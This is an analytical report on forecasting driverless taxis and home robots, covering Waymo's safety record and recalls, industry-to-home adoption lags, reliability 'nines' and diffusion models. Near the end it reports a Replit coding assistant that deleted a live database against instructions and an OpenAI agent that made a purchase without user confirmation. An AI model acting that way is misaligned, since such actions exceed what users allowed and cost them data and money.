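Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an insurer-funded American road safety institute, dates Waymo's public driverless service to 2020 in Phoenix, 2022 in San Francisco, 2023 in Los Angeles and 2024 in Austin, where it began on a limited scale. Driverless shuttle buses near Rotterdam could count as the first public ride, since they started carrying passengers in 1999. But they ran on their own track with magnets in the surface, so they had more in common with the port vehicles than with a taxi.

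By late 2026 Waymo was giving about half a million rides a week. Its fleet had 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*), so each car gave about 16 rides a day. By comparison, American households owned more than 50,000 vehicles for every Waymo car.

Waymo's cars have a good safety record on city streets. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, or about 180 in total instead of more than 1,000. Crashes with serious injuries were reduced by 95%.

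Waymo's 82% figure includes an adjustment for human crashes that police never hear about. Waymo raised the human rate using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. Independent researchers at IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and also found a large reduction, with 81% fewer injury crashes. For all crashes that a person would typically report to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

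Waymo's benchmark for human drivers leaves out freeways, where its cars had the most trouble in 2026. The company recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June and paused freeway rides after its cars entered closed construction zones in more than a dozen incidents (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). It later resumed the rides, but Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9.

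California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, the order followed incidents in which three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that the company had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. Potter, however, counts 15 metropolitan areas in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

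Two recalls followed, each apparently covering the whole fleet. One concerned incidents involving closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these, and its only remedy for now is to keep its cars off freeways. The other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo had already fixed that problem with new software.

Waymo's rivals have had mixed results. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, a year after one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Amazon's Zoox carries passengers in Las Vegas and San Francisco. Tesla opened a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and its fleet was still tiny in October 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides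 a week in late 2025. It is impossible to compare the safety of the American services because, as IIHS notes, only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage.

### Cars to own

IIHS distinguishes several levels of automation. Level 2 cars, which are easy to buy, steer and brake but need constant supervision. Level 3 cars let drivers look away in certain conditions, as long as they can take over when the car alerts them. These cars are very rare; Honda leased 100 in Japan in 2021. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no human within set limits.

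Tesla is the company most likely to change this soon. It now aims to allow unsupervised driving in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but Lambert reports that this will work only for cars that join Tesla's own taxi fleet, and only inside its service zones. Tesla promised owners for years that their cars would earn them money as taxis (Dow, 2026, *Tesla opens search for Cybercab fleet sales*).

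The company also hopes to deliver its Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel, to some customers by the end of 2026. Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Tesla wants you to ride its Cybercab, not own one* that almost all Cybercabs will stay in Tesla's own fleet. Dow (2026) writes in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* that a private buyer couldn't use one yet. If Tesla keeps to its schedule, someone could date the first driverless car for households to 2026, even if the car's owner can't use it yet.

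Even if the 2027 target were met, the lag would be seven years from the first public robotaxis, 19 from the mines and 34 from the port. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also hinted that people might one day own a Waymo car, but he gave no date.

### Did mines and ports predict city streets?

Driverless vehicles worked on closed industrial sites before they carried people through cities, so industrial use was a correct guide to the order of deployment. It was much less useful for predicting the date. Public rides came 27 years after the port vehicles and 12 years after the mining trucks, and nobody in 2008 had a good reason to expect one of those gaps over the other, or over a gap of any other length.

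A forecaster who waited for mines to adopt driverless trucks in large numbers would have been too late to predict when driverless cars would reach the public. Mines had fewer than 1,600 of these trucks in May 2023, almost three years after Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, and more than 70% of the present fleet has arrived since May 2023.

The people behind the robotaxis came mostly from the DARPA races. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's winning team in 2005, started Google's project, and Chris Urmson, the technical director of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, later ran it. The mining industry drew on the same work. Caterpillar sponsored the Carnegie Mellon team and then hired the university to help develop its driverless trucks. So robotaxis developed more from this shared work than from mining trucks.

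Some expertise has moved from streets to mines. Anthony Levandowski, an early engineer on Google's project, co-founded Pronto AI, which now automates haul trucks. Mining Technology reports that Pronto will equip more than 100 trucks for the building materials company Heidelberg Materials.

Driverless mining trucks and taxis also have different problems to solve. A typical mining truck follows a planned path using satellite positioning, while central software keeps it apart from other vehicles. If its sensors detect an obstacle, it can usually stop and wait for help. A taxi that stopped whenever it was unsure would block the street, so it has to predict what other people will do. The first lesson in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that a car needs several kinds of sensor, not just cameras.

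A mine's owner also controls what its trucks encounter. The owner decides who may enter, trains them, and fits their vehicles with equipment that reports their position. If a crew closes a road, a controller can mark it closed in the software so the trucks stay out. Waymo's two November recalls concerned closed lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. Both are common on public roads, but a mine's owner can largely keep trucks from encountering them.

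Distance driven on private roads was a poor measure of readiness for public ones. When Caterpillar's autonomous trucks had driven 124.3 million miles, the company said this was more than twice the autonomous experience of any carmaker, but that lead did not make it the favourite to launch a robotaxi. Waymo's vehicles have since driven more than twice as far on public streets as Caterpillar's trucks had driven at that point.

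Mines were a better guide to who would own driverless vehicles first. Like a mining company, Waymo runs a fleet inside a mapped area, services it at depots and has staff who can help a stuck vehicle remotely. A private owner has none of this, which is one reason to expect fleets to come first elsewhere too.

On public roads, though, passengers rode in driverless vehicles before industry used them to haul freight. Aurora, an American company that Urmson co-founded, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025, five years after the first public robotaxi rides. Within weeks, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request.

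### What companies forecast

Carmakers and technology companies made many dated forecasts in these years, and several are specific enough to score.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people will have access to driverless cars within five years | 2012 | Three years late for rides, still unmet for ownership |
| Nissan: several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | 2013 | Missed |
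| BMW: fully automated cars in production by 2021 | 2016 | Missed |
| Ford: large numbers of cars without steering wheels in ride services by 2021 | 2016 | Missed, and Ford closed its driverless car venture in 2022 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | 2016 | Missed |
| General Motors: large-scale robotaxi services in 2019 | 2017 | Missed, and Cruise opened to the public only in 2022 |
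| Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars within about four years, enough for a million trips a day | 2018 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Musk: more than a million robotaxis in 2020 | 2019 | Missed, with Tesla's first public service in 2025 |

All eight forecasts were too early. Waymo's is the easiest to measure because it included numbers. Even in late 2026, Waymo had about 22% of the cars and provided about 7% of the trips it had planned. Its forecast said "up to", which set a maximum rather than a commitment, but Waymo is unlikely to have expected to fall this far short.

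Brin's forecast was the closest, but only if access means being able to ride in a driverless vehicle rather than buy one. It was also the earliest, so later forecasters did worse despite having more evidence. They had an incentive to predict near dates, which help a company attract investors and engineers.

This list isn't a fair sample, since people remember bold forecasts that failed. Gill Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive anywhere in any conditions. IIHS confirmed in July 2026 that no such car exists. Urmson suggested in 2016 that driverless cars might take three years to arrive in some places and thirty in others. His forecast has held up well, though its wide range made it hard to get wrong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also published cautious dated predictions in 2018.

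Forecasts for mines have instead been too low. When GlobalData counted 3,832 driverless trucks in July 2025, Mining Technology reported that close to 5,000 were expected by the end of 2030, which implies growth of about 5% a year. The count rose 48% in the next twelve months and passed that forecast more than four years early. Some of the trucks counted may still have drivers, but pushing back every driverless forecast because carmakers had missed their dates would have made the error worse.

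## Why do homes often get a machine after industry does?

Household appliances reached homes late largely because they cost too much for the use a family would get from them, and because many homes lacked electricity or enough hot water. Robots that do chores face different obstacles, because homes are cluttered and nobody is on hand to help when the machine gets stuck. It is hard to say how many years each cause adds. Kohli and colleagues list a dozen possible reasons for slow early sales of household products but don't estimate the delay from each. The best evidence therefore comes from comparing machines that faced different obstacles.

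### Controlled surroundings

A company can rearrange a warehouse to suit a robot more easily than a family can rearrange the house it lives in. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes homes as cluttered, unpredictable places where automation has struggled. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, says in ABC News' *San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots* (2026) that even picking objects up off the floor is still a challenge for robots. The first home robots to sell well were vacuum cleaners and mowers, which drive around but don't have to pick up objects.

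But untidy homes can't explain why appliances were late. Dishwashers, refrigerators and microwave ovens all work inside a closed box whose inside is much the same in a hotel as in a family kitchen. Yet dishwashers and refrigerators both took more than twenty years to get from industrial use to the first home product. Engineers can sometimes avoid clutter by enclosing the task, but someone still has to load the machine.

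### Hours of use

Suppose a robot costs $20,000, about what 1X charges for its home humanoid, and lasts four years. It then costs $5,000 a year. A factory that runs it for 4,000 hours a year pays $1.25 an hour. A family that uses it for one hour a day pays about $13.70 an hour. To match the factory's hourly cost, the family would need to buy the robot for about $1,800.

This comparison exaggerates the gap if robots wear out with use rather than age. If the family's robot lasted ten years, it would cost about $5.50 an hour, a little over four times the factory's hourly cost instead of eleven times. Both calculations leave out electricity, repairs and remote help.

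Low use matters more when the machine is expensive. A $200,000 machine, roughly the price of Agility's next warehouse robot, costs $12.50 an hour over four years in the factory and $137 an hour in the home. The factory might still spend less than it would on a worker's wages, but almost any family would do better to hire a cleaner.

Families buy machines that sit idle most of the time, such as cars and washing machines, because they value having them available when needed. Low use therefore seems to delay household adoption until the price falls, rather than prevent it.

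A company can also share one robot among many homes. In July 2026, Tau Robotics, a San Francisco start-up, began offering cleaning by humanoid robots for $30 an hour. A $20,000 robot that did six hours of paid work a day, five days a week, for four years would cost about $3.20 per hour of work. Euronews' *Would you let a humanoid robot clean your home* (2026) reports a waiting list for what appears to be the same service. Tau's chief executive, Alex Koch, told ABC News that many of the first customers had rarely or never hired a human cleaner.

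A service that cleans homes with robots counts as industrial use, just as steam laundries did. Robots could therefore clean a lot of homes before many families own one.

### Trained operators

Koch says current AI can't fully control a humanoid, so a skilled operator still runs each of Tau's robots from a central location with help from AI. The $30 has to cover the operator's time as well as the robot, so sharing the robot saves less than it appears to from the hourly figures.

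Firms have always found it easier than families to supply the skill needed to set up and run a new machine. General Electric could pay staff to spend two years getting its first computer to work, which few families could have done. Robot vacuums avoided the problem because an owner can start one by pressing a button.

Remote operators let companies sell robots to homes sooner, but they can make a robot look more independent than it is. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, raised the same concern about driverless taxis in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suspected that remote staff did more than passengers realised, though he said he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

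The number of robots each operator can supervise would be a useful figure to follow for home robots. A company that needs one operator for every working robot can grow only as fast as it hires, whereas if one person can supervise fifty, labour adds little to the cost of each robot.

### Tolerance for failure

Suppose a home robot does twenty tasks a day and its failures are independent. If it succeeds at 99% of tasks, the chance of a day without failures is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The family will see at least one failure on about 18% of days, or once every five or six days. If it succeeds at 99.9%, they will see at least one on about 2% of days, or once every seven weeks.

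Whether a 99% success rate is good enough depends on what happens when the robot fails. At 20 tasks a day, it would fail about 73 times a year. That would be a minor nuisance if it left a sock on the floor each time, but most families would get rid of a robot that left a tap running that often.

Firms can use robots that fail often because they can pay someone to correct the mistakes. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) points out that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day with 99% reliability will make about 100 mistakes. If each mistake takes two minutes to fix, one attendant on an eight-hour shift can look after two such robots. In a home, a robot that gets stuck after everyone has left for work will probably stay stuck until the evening.

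### Does each nine take the same amount of work?

Karpathy calls progress in reliability a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, at 99% it has two, and at 99.9% it has three. He argues that each nine takes about as much work as the last, although it prevents fewer failures. Over a thousand tasks, going from 90% to 99% prevents 90 failures, while going from 99% to 99.9% prevents nine.

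Karpathy uses this to explain why a good demonstration can come long before a product, since the demonstration may need only the first nine. He remembers a perfect ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, six years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. He told Patel that in his five years at Tesla the team got through perhaps two or three nines, which works out at 1.7 to 2.5 years for each.

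If each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, as Karpathy claims, the failure rate falls exponentially as engineers do more of it. A forecaster who knew how long each nine takes could estimate the delay from the number of nines still needed. A robot that is 90% reliable needs two more nines to reach 99.9%, so at two years per nine it would be ready in four years. A company that hired more engineers might get there sooner, because Karpathy's claim is about work rather than time.

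Measurements partly support Karpathy. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates that the time between failures of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about 0.6 times a year. Each extra nine of reliability is a tenfold improvement, or 3.3 doublings, so it would take about 5.5 years at that rate. That is at least twice as long as Karpathy remembers, though the two estimates may cover different years and kinds of failure. METR found no sign that progress was slowing in any of the fields it examined, which fits his claim that later nines are no harder than earlier ones.

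For software agents, the evidence is less direct. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

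where T₅₀ is the length it completes half the time. The agent can complete tasks about 1/70 as long as T₅₀ with 99% success, and about 1/700 as long with 99.9%. Each further nine divides the length by ten. METR had found that T₅₀ doubled every seven months, so Ord calculated that each nine would take about two more years.

Nobody has properly measured the trend in how long a task AI can complete with high reliability. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring this at a 99% success rate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects the trend at 99% to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, which are similar to each other.

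Ord has since changed his mind about the constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he accepts new evidence that agents are more likely to fail early in a task than later on. The revised formula is

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

Here k is about 0.6 and has hardly changed between models, while λ falls as models improve. When failures are rare, the failure rate is approximately (λt)^k, so cutting it tenfold requires λ to fall by a factor of 10^(1/0.6), or about 46. If λ halves every seven months, that takes 3.2 years. Each extra nine of reliability still takes as long as the one before, but longer than Ord first calculated. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a task length at 99% reliability that is twenty times as long, so Ord regards estimates at this level as deeply uncertain.

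Progress has also sped up. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a 2026 LessWrong post, METR's updated estimates imply that the length of tasks AI can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, each additional nine of reliability would take one year under Ord's first model and 1.7 years under the revised one.

| Basis for the estimate | Years for each further nine |
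|---|---|
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla | 1.7 to 2.5 |
| METR's trend for Tesla | 5.5 |
| Software agents, task length doubling every seven months | 2 to 3.2 |
| Software agents, task length growing tenfold a year | 1 to 1.7 |

It is plausible that each additional nine of reliability takes about the same amount of time, but estimates of that time differ by a factor of more than five. For a robot that needs two more nines, the wait could be anywhere from two to eleven years.

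In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report results that seem to count against steady progress. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and ran each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only a little. Reliability gains were moderate on customer service tasks and barely visible on more open-ended ones.

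But they deliberately measured reliability separately from accuracy. Their score for consistent results on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate. An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, so an agent can become much more useful while its consistency score falls. The results are good evidence that agents remain hard to predict, but not that their failure rates have stopped falling. Predictability would still matter to a family, because they could keep the robot away from chores they knew it did badly.

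### Liability and safety rules

Factories can fence off a heavy robot to keep people safe, but a home robot has to be safe to bump into. Shakespeare argues that this requires light limbs that give way in a collision, and probably an alternative to the usual motors and gearboxes. Lighter limbs would also need less power and smaller batteries. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that work on safety standards was lagging behind the technology.

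Safety rules don't seem to have delayed the first home appliances. Home microwave ovens, for example, were on sale for years before federal standards addressed leaks, and the rules may have helped sales by reassuring buyers. Rules have more clearly delayed driverless cars, because regulators can keep them off a road, as California did with Waymo on freeways.

Evidence on liability is harder to find. An employer can train the people who work near a robot and decide who else may enter, but a household has children and visitors. Insurers will probably charge more for that risk until they have accident records from homes, which they can't get until enough homes have robots. Karpathy also lists law and insurance among the unsettled questions about self-driving.

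### Missing complements

Many products are useless without something else, which economists call a complement. Kohli and colleagues give the example of mobile phones, which need transmission towers. Early appliances often needed electricity or hot water that homes lacked. The effect of a missing complement is hard to separate from the effects of size and price. For example, the first microwave oven to run from an ordinary socket was also smaller and much cheaper than earlier ones.

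Home robots need little more than a socket and an internet connection, so wiring is no longer much of an obstacle, but repairs could be. A factory with fifty robots can keep a technician and a spare on site, while a family with a broken humanoid has to wait for a visit or ship a heavy machine back. A local repair service needs many customers nearby, but people may not want to buy a robot until the service exists. A cleaning company like Tau can avoid this problem by maintaining all its robots in one place.

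### When consumers come first

If these obstacles cause the delay, consumers should be able to get a product before industry does when it is cheap, it needs no installation, its mistakes do little harm and nobody has to reorganise their work to use it. Karpathy's *Power to the people* (2025) gives similar reasons for why individuals took up chatbots early. Physical products are a separate test of this explanation.

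| Product | Obstacle at launch | Who came first |
|---|---|---|
| BlackBerry email phones, around 2000 | Worked best with a company email server | Mainly firms |
| iPhone, 2007 | High price, but nothing to install | Consumers |
| Small camera drones, from 2010 | Few, at about $300 | Consumers |
| 3D printers, late 1980s | Far too expensive for a household | Firms |
| Virtual reality headsets, late 1980s | Cost thousands of dollars and needed a powerful computer | Firms and laboratories |

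The BlackBerry and the iPhone are the most useful comparison because they were similar products with different setup requirements. Companies installed servers so that their staff could read email on a BlackBerry. The iPhone worked on an existing network, and many employees bought one before their employers supported it.

Safety rules in the United States held companies back from using drones more than they did consumers. Until 2016, companies generally needed special permission to fly drones commercially, while hobbyists didn't. But whether companies or consumers got drones first depends on what counts as a drone, since Japanese farmers were already spraying rice from unmanned helicopters around 1990.

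The conditions fit all five cases reasonably well, although that is weak support because the outcomes were already known. They are much worse at predicting how many people will want the product. Kits for home 3D printers went on sale for under $1,000 in 2009, about 21 years after firms started using the technology, which is the same gap as for dishwashers. Printers now cost a few hundred dollars, plug into an ordinary socket and waste only a little plastic when a print fails. Yet few homes have one, probably because most families rarely need a plastic part and designing one takes skill.

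Headsets have also become much cheaper, and companies use them for training and design, but they aren't ordinary household products either. A forecaster who treated industrial use as a sign of wide household adoption would so far have been wrong about both. Either could still spread, so both are censored cases rather than certain failures.

### Which causes also apply to software?

Low use is mostly a problem for physical machines. A family that uses an AI agent for an hour a day doesn't have to buy a computer that sits idle the rest of the time, because the provider can use the same computer to serve other customers. Patel argued that running another copy of a model costs far less than building another car. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". Wiring, repair visits and injuries from a robot's heavy limbs also matter much less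 for software.

Firms' surroundings give them an advantage with robots, but they may lose it with AI software. A warehouse is simpler than a home for a robot, while a company's computer systems are often more complicated than a family's. Karpathy points to old software, security rules and the many systems that have to work together, none of which a person who wants help with a letter has to deal with. AI that takes instructions in ordinary language also reduces the need for trained operators, although Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a request could still change whether some agents succeeded.

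Tolerance for failure matters for software as well as robots. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because a person could check the code before using it. An agent that acts without review lacks that protection. They cite a Replit coding assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Someone has to pay for such mistakes, so liability matters for software too.

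Consumers could adopt AI agents early for tasks whose results they can check or undo, but agents that spend money unsupervised may need a failure rate several orders of magnitude lower.

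## Have past lags improved forecasts?

Knowing how long a product took to reach its first substantial sales has helped researchers predict how fast it would then spread. But no published study seems to have tested the lag that matters for robots, the time a machine spends in industry before a home version goes on sale. The nearest evidence comes from three studies of consumer products and from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who has publicly scored his own dated predictions since 2018.

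### The Bass model

The Bass model assumes that people buy a new product for one of two reasons. Some buy it whatever anyone else does, and others buy it because people around them already have. Let F(t) be the share of eventual buyers who have bought the product by year t, and f(t) the rate at which new buyers are joining them. The model is

f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

The left-hand side is the chance that an eventual buyer who hasn't bought yet does so now. At launch nobody owns the product, so the chance is p. It rises towards p + q as ownership grows. Sales peak after t* years, where

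t* = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Kohli and colleagues estimated p and q for 32 American household products and found averages of 0.0076 and 0.2759. With those values, about 0.8% of eventual buyers buy in the first year. When half of them own the product, the rest are buying at a rate of about 15% a year, and sales peak after 12.7 years. Halving p lowers first-year sales by about 0.4% of the market, which is hard to notice at launch, but it delays the peak to 15.3 years.

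The average p is also a poor guide to a typical product. The 28 products whose sales had peaked took 19.6 years on average to do so, not 12.7. The electric knife and the trash compactor caught on almost at once, and together they make up more than half the sum of the 32 values of p. The median p is only about 0.0015, which puts the peak at about 19 years.

A company launching a product has no sales from which to estimate p and q, and even a few years of sales provide limited help. Kohli and colleagues call the model excellent at describing the past but unreliable early in a product's life. Researchers have therefore looked for other sources of information.

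### A product's own lag

Kohli and colleagues tried forecasting with incubation time, the years between a product's invention and its first substantial sales. They dated invention by the last patent filed before launch. Incubation time averaged 8.3 years and ranged from zero for the electric knife to 23 for the dishwasher.

Products with longer incubation times tended to take longer to reach peak sales, with a correlation of 0.68. Each additional year of incubation was associated with a peak about 1.2 years later. A plausible reason is that the obstacles that deter the first buyers, such as complexity or a lack of complementary goods or services, continue to deter later ones.

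This result depends heavily on the dishwasher, without which the correlation falls to 0.54. The dishwasher's peak date is also doubtful, because it falls in 1961, the last year of dishwasher sales data that Kohli and colleagues used. Only about 7% of American homes had a dishwasher in 1960, so sales almost certainly had further to rise. The 49 years that Kohli and colleagues give is therefore a minimum.

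They then tested whether incubation time improved forecasts. They used the first four, six or eight years of each product's sales to predict how many people would own it one, two and three years later.

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Sales so far | 34.3% |
| Type of product and launch year | 37.8% |
| Type, launch year and incubation time | 31.5% |
| Sales so far, type and launch year | 33.1% |
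| Sales so far, type, launch year and incubation time | 26.1% |

Adding incubation time to all the other inputs cut the error by about a fifth, from 33.1% to 26.1%. The forecasts in the third row, which used incubation time but no sales data, were slightly better than those based on sales alone.

This is the best evidence that a past lag can improve a forecast, but the forecasts covered at most three years, for products that already had several years of sales. Kohli and colleagues don't mention leaving a product out of the data when they predicted its sales. If they kept it in, the improvement would probably be smaller for a new product.

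Incubation time also differs greatly from the lag between industry and home. The refrigerator's incubation time was 8 years, but at least 33 years passed between its routine use in breweries and the first home model. The washing machine's incubation time was 4 years, and its lag between industry and home was at least 28.

The earlier dates for the five appliances and the computer allow a crude check of whether the industrial lag works like incubation time. If it does, machines that spent longer in industry should also have taken longer to reach a fifth of households after the first home product. The correlation between the two periods is about −0.2, which shows no sign of that pattern, but six machines are far too few to rule it out.

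### Predicting the takeoff

Golder and Tellis (1997), in *Will It Ever Fly?*, tried to predict the year a new product's sales take off. They studied 31 kinds of household product. According to *Take-off Disruption*, lecture notes on the method, 11 were products that researchers usually study, 10 were recent introductions and 10 were added while the paper was under review.

Golder and Tellis first needed a rule for recognising a takeoff, because a product that sells a hundred units can triple its sales and still be obscure. Their rule demands a larger percentage jump when sales are small than when they are large. They then modelled the hazard rate, here the yearly chance that a product still waiting takes off:

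h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βz)

Here h₀(t) is the chance that a standard product of that age takes off, z stands for factors such as price and the share of households that own the product, and β measures how much they matter. For example, a price cut that doubles exp(βz) raises a product's chance of taking off this year from 10% to 20%.

The model's average error was 1.9 years when it predicted takeoff at a product's introduction, and 1.2 years when it predicted one year ahead. Products introduced after the Second World War took off after six years on average, when their price had fallen to 63% of its original level. Products from before the war took 18 years. Some of that difference may be due to truncation, since no product introduced in the 1980s had been on the market for 18 years by 1997.

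An error of under two years is less impressive than it sounds because takeoff comes very early. Only 1.7% of households owned the typical post-war product when it took off. The personal computer took off in 1982 but didn't reach a fifth of American homes until about ten years later. Golder and Tellis also acknowledge that price and ownership partly result from rising sales, so the model may exaggerate how much a price cut would help.

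Forecasters also can't easily apply these times to another country or type of product. Chandrasekaran and Tellis (2008), in *Global Takeoff of New Products*, followed 16 products in 31 countries and found that takeoff times differed substantially between rich and poor countries and between products for work and products for fun. Products took off fastest in Japan and Norway.

### Counting the firms

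The number of companies selling a product may be a better signal of when sales will take off than its price. In *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002), Agarwal and Bayus studied 30 innovations and found that the entry of new firms explained takeoff times better than anything else they tested. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* reports that the number of competitors rose before sales surged in each of these markets.

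Agarwal and Bayus argue that early products are primitive and that new competitors improve them. More firms can also mean more shops, advertising and the infrastructure a product needs. These effects would explain why sales of turbojet engines took off even though prices were rising. In later work, Bayus and colleagues found that rapid price falls discouraged new firms from entering, so cutting prices quickly might delay a takeoff.

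Some of the link between entry and takeoff could come from how entry is calculated. Bayus and colleagues divide new firms by all firms in the market each year, then average that ratio over the years before takeoff. Every firm is new in the first year, so the ratio starts at 1. If they include that year, the average for a market that takes off after two years must be at least 0.5, even if no other firm joins. The average for a market that takes 30 years could be as low as 0.03. Their averages are 0.81 for the compact disc player, which took two years, and 0.05 for the dishwasher, which took 30.

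The rise in the number of firms before each takeoff doesn't depend on this ratio, so it is the more useful finding for a forecaster. But it could give false alarms, as the rush into home robots in the early 1980s might have.

### Borrowing from similar products

People who use industrial lags to forecast home robots assume by analogy that a new machine will follow the path of an older one. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) tested this kind of reasoning on American consumer electronics in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They estimated p and q for 23 older products, such as the video recorder and the fax machine, using sales up to 1995. They then used those values to forecast the yearly sales of 21 newer products, including digital cameras and smartphones.

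They measured each year's error as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales. For a product averaging a million units a year, an error of 50% means the forecast was typically wrong by half a million units.

| How they chose p and q | Average error |
|---|---|
| Best fit to the new product's actual sales | 13.7% |
| The best single older product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 older products | 53.3% |
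| Average of the five most similar | 53.4% |
| Regression on the products' features | 53.8% |
| The most similar product | 64.9% |
| One older product picked at random | 69.3% |
| Averages from two earlier publications | 69.0% and 103.1% |

Every method that a company could have used before launch had an average error above 50%. These figures understate the error, because Goodwin and colleagues worked out the eventual size of each market from sales that nobody could have known in advance. Companies made similar errors without any such method. Goodwin and colleagues cite a 1967 study of 16 firms whose forecasts for new consumer products were wrong by 49% on average.

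Choosing the most similar product was not significantly better than choosing one at random. Goodwin and colleagues compared the products on 13 features, including price, portability and whether people used them for entertainment. There was usually an older product with a fairly similar sales pattern (the best match had an error of only 30.1%), but comparing these features didn't identify it. Averaging several products helped much more, and most of the benefit came from the first five or six.

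That result is a reason for forecasters not to argue at length about whether a home robot is more like a washing machine or a television. They would probably do better to average the lags of several past machines, including some that don't seem very similar to a home robot.

However, averaging can't correct for a change that affects all new products. The newer electronics had higher values of q, so sales accelerated more once people started buying. The regression forecasts underestimated q by 0.26 on average, a large error when typical values are around 0.3. Short sales records tend to exaggerate q, but Goodwin and colleagues still found an increase after allowing for this, and a forecaster in 1995 could not have seen that increase in the older products.

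### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks co-founded iRobot and has worked on AI and robots for fifty years. On January 1, 2018, he published a long list of predictions with target dates, and he has promised to score them every year until 2050. He based them on how slowly earlier technologies spread, using his own experience rather than a statistical model.

Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the different speeds at which technology develops and spreads. A research idea takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, while excitement about it can build within months. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread widely, and hardware needs longer. Reshaping the economy takes over fifty years of large-scale use. He cites Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991 but that Microsoft adopted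 only in 2012.

Sood and Van den Bulte found some acceleration in how household products spread, and the rise in q also suggests faster adoption. Brooks was therefore too dismissive when a reader asked whether these periods were getting shorter and he replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different". But the acceleration is far too small to reduce decades to a couple of years.

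Many of Brooks's dates have the form "no earlier than", which makes them easier to get right. He marks such a prediction as correct once the year arrives without the event, even if the event never happens. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5%, so he was right, but the date gives little idea of when their share will reach 30%.

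The table lists some of Brooks's predictions about cars and robots. The outcomes are based on his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), his mid-year update, and Waymo's record since then.

| Prediction from January 2018 | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops | Not before 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Waymo offers something close to this |
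| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo operates in 13 to 15 areas |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | Not before 2026 | None by mid-2026, according to Brooks |
| The same robot as an expensive product | Not before 2030 | Open |
| The same robot as an affordable product | Not before 2035 | Open |
| A robot that carries parcels from a vehicle into a house, in routine use | Not before 2028 | No sign of one, according to Brooks |

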